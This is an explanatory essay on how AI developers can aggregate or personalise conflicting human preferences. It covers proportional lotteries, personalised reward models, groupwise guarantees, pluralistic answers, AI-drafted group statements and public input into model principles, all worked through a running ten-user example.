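Every user would be better off with C than with any of the lotteries, and the exactly proportional lottery is the worst of them. Kim and colleagues' method improves on it only because the method cannot detect that C is nobody's first choice, and so gives C a larger share than its number of supporters justifies.

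This does not depend on the particular numbers. If A is worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other, and B the reverse, then a compromise whose utilities for the two groups add up to more than 1 always allows something better for both groups than a lottery between A and B. For example, if the six value C at only 0.5, choosing C 78% of the time and A 22% of the time is worth 0.61 to each of them and 0.47 to each of the four, compared with 0.60 and 0.40 under random dictatorship. Proportional lotteries therefore make most sense when the available compromises are poor.

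They are inefficient because every user faces the same odds. The four who prefer B still get A 60% of the time, and the six who prefer A get B 40% of the time, so on average users have a 52% chance of getting their favourite. With ten equally popular views, the chance would be 10%.

A defender can point to the results over many questions. In the earlier example of 100 prompts where the same six users always form the majority, a system that maximises average utility gives each of them 100 and the other four nothing. Random dictatorship gives the six 60 each and the four 40 each. The total falls from 600 to 520, but nobody loses every time, and Broome's account of fairness supports giving the weaker side a chance when people have equal claims. The lottery also doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. It is stable too. If opinion moves from 51–49 to 49–51, majority rule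 switches completely from one answer to the other, while a proportional system changes its output by two percentage points.

These arguments depend on the disagreement being a real difference of opinion. If 30% of raters overlook a bug and prefer the faulty program, a proportional system will produce the faulty program 30% of the time, whereas a simple majority vote would have removed it. A proportional system will also sometimes give a dangerous answer that a few raters liked. A developer has to separate mistakes and harmful requests from legitimate disagreement before reproducing views in proportion, which is hard to do with anonymous comparisons.

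Random sampling may be a poor way to handle even legitimate disagreement. Someone who asks about a moral controversy once will see one side's answer, with no sign that another draw would have produced the opposite. Halpern and colleagues say that pairwise calibration may be unsuitable for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that neutral answers can have a hidden slant and that frequent refusals make a system less useful. Random draws are better suited to requests for stories, images or recommendations, because variety is useful and a user can easily ask again.

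Separate draws can also produce combinations of opinions that hardly anyone holds, such as a strictly religious answer to one question and a firmly secular answer to the next. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, to compare a model fine-tuned on different demographic groups with one instructed to play members of those groups. The fine-tuned model came closer to the real shares on individual questions but was worse at reproducing which answers go together, and neither model reproduced those combinations well. Drawing one reward model and keeping it for a whole conversation should make the answers more coherent, as long as each reward model represents a view that people actually hold.

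A model can match the overall shares and still serve every group badly. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer answer A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that gives A to the first group 20% of the time and to the second group 80% matches the overall 50–50 split but reverses the preferences of both groups.

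## Can each user or group simply get a different answer?

If the system could identify which group each of the ten users belonged to, it could give A to the six and B to the four. Everyone would then get a utility of 1, compared with an average of 0.66 if everyone gets C. Nobody would lose out to anyone else, so the developer would not need a rule for combining the users' views.

Personalisation gives different users or groups different responses based on what is known of their preferences. It suits matters such as length or tone, where each person's answer affects only that person. But it still requires some aggregation, because the system has to estimate what each user wants, usually with the help of other people's feedback, and some answers have to be the same for everybody.

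### Adding the user to the reward model

A standard reward model gives a response the same score for every user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds an input that describes the user. A network called the encoder takes several comparisons by one person and produces a probability distribution over a latent variable v, which is a list of numbers with no preset meanings. The distribution can be wide when the comparisons reveal little. The reward model then gives the score r(x, y, v).

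The developer trains both networks together, minimising for each user

−Σ log P(winner preferred to loser, given v) + λ × KL(encoder's distribution ‖ default distribution)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with personal scores. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from a default shared by all users, which keeps it from overfitting to a few comparisons. The constant λ sets the size of this penalty. Among the ten users, one comparison between A and B would be enough to tell the groups apart.

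Comparisons do not determine the scale of a person's scores, and Poddar and colleagues found that scores of very different sizes made it hard to train one policy for all users. They therefore replaced each score with the average chance that the user prefers the response to the others, which is again the Borda score. For each of the six, A scores 1, C scores 0.5 and B scores 0, however much they value C. That does no harm if everyone gets their favourite, but it would matter if a developer later added the users' scores together.

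In the first experiments, the researchers simulated two types of user, one that always preferred the more helpful response and one that always preferred the more honest. They kept only the pairs of responses on which the two types disagreed. With GPT-2, the method correctly predicted 75% of choices, compared with 50% for a pooled reward model. With four types of user, the figures were 61% and 53%.

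However, Kim and Kim (2026) later found, in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the reward model can learn to ignore the latent variable. A developer could then believe a system was personalised when it treated everyone alike. This can happen because the reward model can predict many judgments from the text alone, and the penalty then pushes the encoder back to its default. In a test with four types of user and a 3-billion-parameter model, variational preference learning predicted 57.0% of choices correctly, compared with 57.1% for a pooled Bradley-Terry model.

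Kim and Kim's fix is to create an artificial opposite for each user by swapping the winner and loser in every comparison. They train the encoder to give the two users mirror-image descriptions, which prevents it from giving everyone the same one. In the ten-user example, one group ranks the answers A, C, B and the other ranks them B, C, A, so each group is the other's opposite. Accuracy rose to 61.6% with four types of user, but only from 62.4% to 63.3% with two. Even the improved model predicted the simulated users' preferences only modestly better than guessing, which would get 50%.

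### Shared prototypes and written profiles

Another design describes each user as a blend of a few typical ones. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, represent responses as points in a space and assume that each user has an ideal point there and prefers whichever response lies closer to it. The ideal point of user i is a weighted average of K prototypes:

ideal point of i = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

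The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The model learns the prototypes and the space from everyone's comparisons, so for a new user it has to learn only the weights.

Suppose the three answers lie on a line, with A at 0, C at 0.5 and B at 1. The ideal point is 0 for the six users and 1 for the four. For a new user who has given no feedback, Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the average ideal point of the users already seen, which is 0.4. C is closest to 0.4, so the new user gets the compromise. If C were at 0.9, A would be closest and the new user would get the majority's favourite. Until new users give feedback, the answers they get depend on an aggregate of other users' preferences.

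The prototypes also limit which views the model can represent, because every ideal point has to lie between them. If a person's tastes are more extreme than any prototype, or differ in a direction the prototypes don't cover, the model will place that person closer to other people than they really are.

Latent variables and blends are hard for a user to check. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) instead describes people in ordinary language. A language model reads examples of a rater's judgments and writes a short account of the values behind them, which another model uses to predict the rater's judgments of new items. The paper reports that these profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in the examples and contained more useful information than demographic details did. Grouping raters by profile also explained their judgments better than grouping them by the most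 predictive demographics.

A written profile comes closest to recording a person's reasons, which comparisons leave out. A user could also, in principle, read and correct it. The paper leaves open whose values such profiles describe badly, what happens when a profile contains conflicting values, and whether people feel well represented by their profiles.

### Choosing whose verdicts count

Predicting individuals' judgments can also let a designer choose whose judgments to aggregate. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) starts from a dataset labelled by raters with known characteristics. The designer specifies the makeup of a jury, for instance by reserving half of the seats for members of a group that the decision affects. For each new example, the system repeatedly draws raters to fill those seats and predicts how each would judge it. It averages the predictions within each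 jury and returns the median of those averages, along with charts that let the designer explore how the verdict was reached.

Suppose twelve jurors score the answers by their utilities. If each side has six seats, A and B each score 0.5 and C scores 0.65, so C wins. If the majority has nine seats, A scores 0.75 and C scores 0.675, so A wins. A beats C whenever the majority holds more than two thirds of the seats.

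Jury learning gives the designer a great deal of power over the result. In ordinary RLHF, whose judgments dominate depends on recruitment and chance, and few people notice. Jury learning requires somebody to make that choice openly, so others can challenge it. The method does not determine which choice is right, and its predictions about a small group are only as good as the labels that group supplied.

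### When the system knows little about a user

A personalised system knows little about many of its users. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,830 questions, each asked by a different person and paired with a list of what that person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these wishes and one that deliberately did not. Human raters gave the two kinds of answer fairly similar marks for general helpfulness (about 4.9 and 4.4 out of 5) but very different marks for meeting the person's wishes (4.9 and 1.5).

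The main results come from reward models that were given the question and both answers but no information about the person. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, picked the right one between 72% and 76% of the time, depending on the topic. Ma and colleagues explain that a model can beat chance without knowing the user because personal wishes partly overlap with what most people want. The small difference in general quality between the answers may also have helped. Variational preference learning scored between 58% and 67%, and PAL scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers had to adapt both methods because the data contained only one question per person, so these scores are better evidence of how the methods handle unfamiliar users than of how well they use a long history.

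When the researchers gave the reward models up to ten items from the person's past activity, accuracy fell, because reward models have not been trained to use such material. Accuracy recovered, and was often higher than with no history, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely wishes. When the reward models were given the person's actual wishes, accuracy was almost perfect. The difficulty is mainly in working out what someone wants, and much less in recognising an answer that provides it.

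When a user has little data, some methods also use information about similar people. *P-GenRM* (2026) combines signals from the individual and from a prototype group. In a test on users with little data, its rank correlation was 0.638, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.619 for the best competing model, a much larger general one.

Asking a few well-chosen questions seems to help more. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often also want worked examples. The system uses these patterns to choose questions for a new user and to predict preferences it never asks about. Its predictions matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and it needed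 less than half as many interactions.

These averages do not show how people with unusual combinations of preferences fared, and such people are the most likely to suffer from this approach. Let p be the chance that a newcomer ranks the answers as the six do. The expected utilities are then

A: p  B: 1 − p  C: 0.6 + 0.1p

A is best if p is above 67%, B is best if p is below 36%, and C is best in between. The calculation is the same as for the jury, but with one person's possible preferences in place of many people's actual ones. If the system's only information is that 60% of users belong to the majority, it gives the newcomer C.

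Suppose the system learns that the newcomer is under 30, and that 80% of users under 30 agree with the majority. Giving A instead of C raises the expected utility from 0.68 to 0.80. But the 20% who prefer B now get nothing, whereas they would have got C, which they value at 0.6, if the system had ignored their age. Personalising based on weak evidence about a group can therefore leave its unusual members worse off than not personalising. Asking the newcomer whether they prefer A or B would prevent this.

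### A guarantee for every listed group

None of these designs promises anything to a particular group. The method that Brodkey and Tamez published with Aaron Roth in October 2026 does so for every group on the developer's list. They call it groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF). The system keeps a lottery over answers and a weight for each group, then learns as follows:

1. When a user arrives, the system mixes the lotteries of all the groups that user belongs to, according to their weights.
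2. It draws one answer from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and asks the user which is better.
3. In the lottery of each of the user's groups, it moves probability toward the winner and away from the loser.
4. It gives more weight to groups whose lotteries would have done better than the mixture.
5. After the last comparison, it averages the mixtures from every round into one policy, which serves new users according to their groups.

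Each user makes only one comparison, but that comparison counts for every group the user belongs to.

The first guarantee concerns votes. With high probability, and for all listed groups at once, no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than a small margin in comparisons averaged over the group. For a group that makes up a share s of T users, with m possible answers, this margin shrinks roughly in proportion to

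√((m − 1) / (T × s))

A group with 1% of the users therefore needs ten times as many comparisons in total as a group with 10%.

To get from votes to utility, the second guarantee assumes that people's choices vary randomly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, with inverse temperature η. The argument that limits the distortion of NLHF for a whole population then also applies within each group, so with enough data every group's distortion is at most D(η), or 2.53 at η = 5. Brodkey and Tamez prove that no method with one comparison per user can guarantee any group lower distortion in the worst case. If group membership reveals nothing about preferences, varying the answers by group cannot help, and the limit for a single lottery still applies.

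Groups whose members agree can expect more. Call the best average utility that any single lottery could give a group its benchmark, and let the shortfall be how much more the members would get if each received their own favourite. With enough data,

group's average utility ≥ benchmark − (D(η) − 1) × shortfall

If the developer lists the six and the four as separate groups, neither has a shortfall, and the policy has to give A to the six and B to the four. If the developer lists only one group containing everyone, the benchmark is 0.66 and the shortfall is 0.34. At η = 5, this formula then guarantees an average of only 0.14, while the general limit on distortion guarantees 0.26.

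The coffee test used ratings by 3,369 people to simulate one comparison per person, then evaluated the resulting policies on people left out of training. One of the six overlapping groups included everyone, and the others were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the average distortion of the worst-served group. A distortion of 1 means that a group did as well as it would under its own best lottery.

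| Method | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 |
| The same method with everyone as one group | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |
| Each coffee equally often | 1.12 |

GLHF had the lowest distortion in every group, but the random policy in the last row, which learned nothing, came close. Both methods that gave everyone the same lottery raised average utility but lowered it for several groups, so their worst-served group did worse than the random policy's worst-served group.

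The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes η infinite. The theory guarantees nothing in that case, so the good result is evidence about this dataset and not a test of the guarantee. With noisier choices (η = 4), the figures were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. The researchers also used a reserved sample of the ratings to help choose the groups, so that some would have tastes that differed from the average. A developer who knew less about the population might choose less useful groups.

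Each benchmark is a group average, so the guarantee protects named groups but not the individuals in them. Listing every person as a separate group would not solve this, because the margin of error depends on how many comparisons each group supplies, and each person supplies only one.

### The case for personalising by default

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (June 2026), Gârbacea argued that developers should stop training for an average user who may not exist. A model trained on pooled feedback suits someone badly on formality, detail and style if they are in the minority on all three. If three independent traits each divide people 60–40, only 22% of people are in the majority on every trait.

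Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement because users in the minority get better service and nobody else gets worse service. This is true for the ten users as long as the answers are private. Letting each user choose A or B, instead of giving everyone A, raises the utility of the four from 0 to 1 without lowering the utility of the six.

The position paper also answers several objections. One is that most people are already satisfied, to which Gârbacea replies that they have nothing to compare their current system with, and that an average hides people who are served badly. Another is that a model for every user would cost too much. Developers can instead store a small set of extra parameters for each person, and one existing system serves thousands of these sets from a single graphics processor. A third is that preferences are unstable. Gârbacea replies that some, such as communication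 style, last longer than others, and that a system should treat lasting and short-lived preferences differently.

Gârbacea's reply on data is less convincing. Gârbacea argues that a few examples per user are enough, citing gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a 2024 benchmark. But Ma and colleagues found that adding a raw history made reward models less accurate, which suggests that whether a few examples are enough depends heavily on how a system uses them.

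Gârbacea accepts that a system with a detailed profile of a person could learn which arguments work best on them, but says that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is manipulation too. This uses the word too broadly, because a one-sided default can be unfair, but it does not exploit what the system knows about one user's weaknesses.

The proposal is more moderate than its title, because it keeps some behaviour the same for all users:

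| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalise | Tone, length, format, level of expertise, language |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

The middle row contains most of the disagreements that a religious or political minority is likely to lose. For these, Gârbacea asks for transparency, user control and limits on reinforcing harmful patterns, which still leaves a developer with much to decide.

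### Answers that have to be the same for everyone

Dai and Fleisig separate preferences, which a system can personalise, from universal judgments, which have to affect all users. Their example of a preference is the best way to explain a maths problem, and their example of a universal judgment is the best way to discuss a conspiracy theory. A student who prefers diagrams can have them without affecting anyone else, but how a widely used system treats a conspiracy theory affects people who never asked about it.

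Such effects can make a shared answer better than personalised ones. Suppose people act on the answers they get, and every user loses 0.1 for each person who receives the answer that user ranks last. If the six get A and the four get B, each of the six loses 0.4 and ends up with 0.6, while each of the four loses 0.6 and ends up with 0.4. Giving everyone C is worth 0.7 to each of the six and 0.6 to each of the four, so both groups would now prefer that compromise. The harm has to be a real effect, such as the spread of a disease after bad medical advice. Disapproval of what other people read is a weaker reason for limiting their choice.

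Sometimes there can be only one answer, for example when a council uses an AI system to draft its official policy. The developer or the council then needs a rule for combining views. Dai and Fleisig mention political theorist David Miller's argument that the Borda count often works well, but key moral decisions may demand majority rule. Majority rule selects A among the ten users, so the four would get nothing on those key decisions.

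Safety rules are shared decisions as well. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tiers of control. National or international authorities set restrictions that nobody can remove, the provider may add its own, and users adjust what remains. This gives each person a protected say, but only within limits set by others.

Those limits can decide the outcome. If the six could vote to rule out B, the four would again have to choose between A and C. Kirk and colleagues wrote before companies had personalised public chatbots on a large scale. Their framework deals more with the level at which a restriction belongs than with how people at that level should settle a disagreement. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and a right to contest the rules, much as legal systems make laws for people with different values.

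### What personalisation costs the user

A system must identify a minority's members before it can answer them differently. GLHF needs each user's group memberships during and after training, and other methods need a record of past choices. Gârbacea warns that systems can infer political views, health or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences. People whose beliefs could get them into trouble may benefit most from answers that suit them, but they may also suffer most if their profiles leak. Some will sensibly refuse to be profiled and will then get the default answer that aggregation produces.

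Kirk and colleagues also warn of essentialism, in which a system treats a few traits as if they defined a person. The example of users under 30 shows that this can happen even when the statistics are correct. The risk is greater when a system never checks its guesses with the user, because someone who keeps receiving A has no chance to choose B. Asking users directly or letting them edit a written profile would help, although Kirk and colleagues count the effort of giving feedback as a burden on users.

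Even a perfectly accurate profile of a user can cause harm. Kirk and colleagues expect personalised models to strengthen people's existing biases and increase polarisation across society. Their evidence comes largely from social media and recommendation systems, so it supports a concern about chatbots more than a measured effect. Shared answers carry the opposite risk. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

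How much this matters depends on what is personalised. If A and B differ only in length, the six users who get A don't need to know that the other four read a longer version. If A and B are opposing answers to a moral question, each user sees only the side they already favour, with no sign that anyone disagrees. Gârbacea proposes that systems satisfy people's preferences subject to a minimum diversity of views, and notes that many users don't want to be trapped in a bubble. A system that followed this advice would give A to the six who prefer it and also tell them about B.

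## Can one answer or one set of principles carry several views?

Most of the rules so far choose among existing answers. A language model can also write a new one, such as an answer that explains why some people favour A and others favour B. This lets developers combine people's views, and sometimes their reasons, instead of only their rankings. They can do this in a single answer, in a statement written for a group, or in the principles a system follows on every topic.

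### Covering the range of reasonable views

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of pluralism in AI models:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers.
- A steerably pluralistic model reflects a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

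Steerable pluralism resembles personalisation, and distributional pluralism is the goal of the proportional rules. An Overton pluralistic model would give all ten users the same answer, covering both A and B. The term "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if almost everyone would agree with it whatever their background. They call it reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. To find reasonable answers, a developer could survey people, group similar replies, and keep the groups with enough support.

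Whether a minority's view is included can depend on how much support the developer requires. Four of the ten users support B, so it would be included if the developer required 30% support but not if the developer required 50%. Sorensen and colleagues also let the developer rule out some answers directly, for example on safety grounds.

Setting the bar too low creates false balance, which misleads readers by giving a fringe claim as much space as a well-supported one. One remedy is to state how much support or certainty each view has. An answer that reported the 6–4 split would pass both the share test and the recoverability test. But the answer has to be long enough to include several views, and a system that must either carry out a request or refuse it cannot do both.

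Early systems for including several views in one answer combined a general model with several models trained for particular communities, then used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train one small model to cover several perspectives on its own.

Developers can also ask people whether they recognise their views in an answer. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) makes this the test of neutrality on controversial topics. The developer surveys people on each side and asks whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, even though it also includes others. The best answer gets the highest approval possible with the same percentage approving on each side. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

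Stray rejects a simpler definition, under which a neutral system never changes anyone's political opinions. A system trained to meet that definition might hide good arguments or even lie to stop people from changing their minds.

Suppose 90% of one side and 40% of the other approve of a first draft, while 70% of each side approve of a second. Stray's rule selects the second, even if one side is nine times as large as the other. The rule is less clear about a third draft, approved by 90% of one side and 75% of the other. This draft fails the requirement of equal percentages, although more people on each side approve of it than of the second. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which favors the third draft. This seems the better reading, because lowering approval on both sides to make it equal benefits nobody.

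Somebody still has to decide what the sides are. If the survey includes only two, an answer can get a perfect score without mentioning a third view.

### Several responses to choose from

A system can also show a user several responses and let the user pick one. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, work out how much this can achieve when the system knows nothing about the individual user. They compare a set of k responses with any single response from a rival system. The set wins if the user likes one of its responses at least as much as the rival's.

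Cai and Zheng prove that, whatever people's preferences are, some policy wins with an average share of users of at least

k / (k + 1)

when the system draws k responses from it independently. That is 67% for two responses, 90% for nine and 99% for 99. No method can guarantee more.

The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit one response and a random user picks the best. If all the players use the same policy, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another response, so no response can beat k draws from the equilibrium policy more than 1/(k + 1) of the time.

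Nothing better is possible in general. Suppose there are a huge number of responses, and users rank them in every possible order equally often. A rival response picked at random is then as likely as any of the k to be a user's favourite among the k + 1.

The guarantee protects large minorities. If more than 1/(k + 1) of users share a favourite response, the policy must give it some chance of appearing. With two responses, the threshold is one third, so the policy must sometimes offer B, which four of the ten users prefer. Nash learning from human feedback fails here because it gives A every time, which leaves those four users with a choice between two copies of A.

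Independent draws are a little wasteful because they can repeat an answer. If the system draws A with a 60% chance and B with a 40% chance, two draws match 52% of the time. Even so, 76% of users on average find their favourite among the two, compared with 52% for a single draw. Deliberately showing both A and B would satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because developers can train an ordinary single-response model and generate the responses in parallel.

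Offering several responses lets users recognise their own view when it appears and see that others exist. But a view that is the favourite of 1% of people is not guaranteed to appear unless the system offers 100 responses, too many for anyone to read. Cai and Zheng suggest that a second model could predict which response the user would pick. That would save effort, but it would bring back the profiling that personalisation requires, and the user would no longer see the alternatives.

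### Statements that represent a group

Some decisions need a summary of what a whole group thinks. On platforms such as Polis, which governments have used for public consultations, participants write statements and vote on each other's. The summary can include only statements that somebody submitted. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write new statements.

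Their method produces a slate, or short list, of k statements for n people. It asks the model two kinds of question: how well a given statement would capture a given person's view, and which possible statement would best suit a group of a given size. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the statement that does best by the least satisfied member of some group of n/k people.
2. Add it to the slate and match it to the n/k people it suits best.
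3. Remove those people and repeat until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues prove that if the model answers perfectly, the slate satisfies what they call balanced justified representation. Each statement on the slate represents an equal number of people, as nearly as possible. In addition, no group of at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while each rating the statement that represents them below that level. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not only those on a fixed list.

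Suppose A, B and C are the only possible statements for the ten users, and each user's utility for a statement measures how well it captures that user's view.

| Statements on the slate | Users per statement | Slate | What represents the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | C | C |
| 2 | 5 | A, C | C |
| 5 | 2 | A three times, B twice | B |

With two statements, the four are one person short of the five they need for B. Whoever chooses the number of statements therefore also decides how large a minority must be to get its own. The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it requires only that one member of a group have a good statement. A one-statement slate containing only A would meet it, although the method itself selects C.

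In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues collected written opinions from 100 US residents and turned them into five statements. They then matched each statement to 20 people from a new sample of 100. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is unusually direct evidence that people can find their own views in a collective result. However, the trial covered only one topic, and with five statements, a group smaller than a fifth of the population is not guaranteed representation.

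Language models make errors, so Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, prove a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as those errors grow. They also limit the total length of the statements instead of fixing their number. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, they think two statements of equal length would mislead readers about how common each opinion is. Their rule gives the majority opinion 90% of the space.

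Stray's rule would instead require equal approval from both sides, regardless of their size. The two aims suit different purposes. A summary of public opinion should show how many people hold each view, but an account of the arguments for each position should not give one less space because few people accept it.

### The Habermas Machine

A group that has to act together may need one statement that most members can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system to write such statements. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

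Groups of about five people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion with reasons. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that near-identical statements cannot distort, and showed the group the top statements. The members ranked these, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then ranked revised statements.

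The Schulze method always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, so it would choose A for the ten users if A, B and C were the only drafts. Any protection for the four has to come from new drafts and from their chance to criticise.

In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues paid people to act as mediators and write statements for the same groups. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. In other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Tessler and colleagues confirmed in a separate test that the criticisms themselves improved the statements.

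To measure how the system treated minorities, the researchers used software to place each text on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements, so criticism gave dissenters more influence than their numbers alone would have. But the scale only measures which way a statement leans, and a statement could lean toward the minority without including its reasons.

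People's opinions also converged. The gap between the two sides' shares of a group widened by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion in full agreement rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. The initial majority gained support in about 30% of discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved toward the majority because they had seen more statements leaning that way.

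After two thirds of the discussions, participants said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Most people could therefore recognise their view in the final statement, partly because some had changed their minds. Those people lost standing if they changed their minds because they felt worn down, but not if they heard a better argument. The ratings do not show which happened.

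The system gives every participant an equal vote, but it counts predicted votes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later discussion of the system, warns that language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or another language. Those people's votes would then represent them less well, even though they count equally.

The Habermas Machine does not check facts or judge whether an opinion is reasonable, so a badly informed group can get a badly informed statement. Tessler and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the questions carefully. They also acknowledge that private exchanges with a machine do not build relationships between participants. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a response to their research, stresses that AI should strengthen this human side of deliberation, not replace it.

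### Public input to written principles

Developers can also combine views before the system answers any question, by writing principles for it to follow. Aggregation is still a problem because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a list of principles itself combines preferences, and someone still has to decide what to do when principles conflict.

In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose principles and vote on each other's. Anthropic then trained a model on the result.

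OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI publishes its principles, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

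People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An average of 80% could mean that everyone disagreed occasionally, or that a fifth of participants disagreed every time.

Researchers and a language model turned the differences into proposed changes. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Its internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. The company focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, acknowledging that on some matters "no single default will satisfy everyone". It suggested that future versions could have several defaults for different value systems.

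This process offers a minority less than the slates or the group statements do, because a view has to be widely shared before it can change anything. But OpenAI also published the participants' judgments, so others can see the disagreement that the document leaves out.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), models often face questions with no moral answer that everyone could accept. The company divides its principles into hard rules, which nobody can override, and defaults, which users and developers can change. Hard rules mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe, cause physical harm or break the law. Objectivity is a default, so a user can ask for an answer from a particular point of view. One of the four could get B this way, but anyone who doesn't ask gets the default. Any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec. Staff from across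 the company approve the final text, and they consider public feedback but are not bound by it.

In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. Askell wrote most of it, with contributions from many other people and several Claude models. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to rank possible responses. These rankings serve some of the same purpose as raters' comparisons in RLHF.

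Claude's constitution forbids a few things outright, such as helping to create biological weapons. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* argues that it otherwise mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values, and quotes Anthropic's aim that Claude be "fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". A Lawfare article objects that the document's emphasis on privacy, autonomy and individual wellbeing reflects the outlook of rich Western democracies. If so, people from other traditions might not recognise their own values in Claude, even if they find it even-handed between political parties.

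Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 people were interviewed about how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. The company says it uses such research to change Claude's behaviour. The group was far larger than OpenAI's, but participants described their experiences rather than voting on principles.

They were also all users. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes poll results in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Dai also notes that a typical academic study pays participants up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that it is unclear how this affects who takes part.

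### AI representatives for individuals

Few people have time to discuss every principle that might affect them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether an AI system could do this for them. A "pluralistic agent" interviews one person about a topic, then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and another AI system drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion continues.

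In early tests with simulated people, the agents wrote policies in ordinary language and agreed at the first opportunity every time. The researchers therefore switched to a task that made agreement harder, dividing a budget among four priorities for AI safety. The early result is a warning that people may all approve of a group statement because it leaves the difficult choices open.

In the main experiment, 746 people in the United States each went through three processes in random order:

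| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI system, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which joined the discussion | 6.9 |
| Direct discussion | Joined the discussion in person | 7.6 |

Most participants preferred to speak for themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in perceived fairness was not statistically significant.

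The 68% figure matches the questionnaire that people filled in after each process. The other measures of satisfaction were less favourable to the agents. The effect sizes imply that the agents recovered about 58% of the gap when people compared all three processes at the end, and about 40% in the ratings they gave during the discussions.

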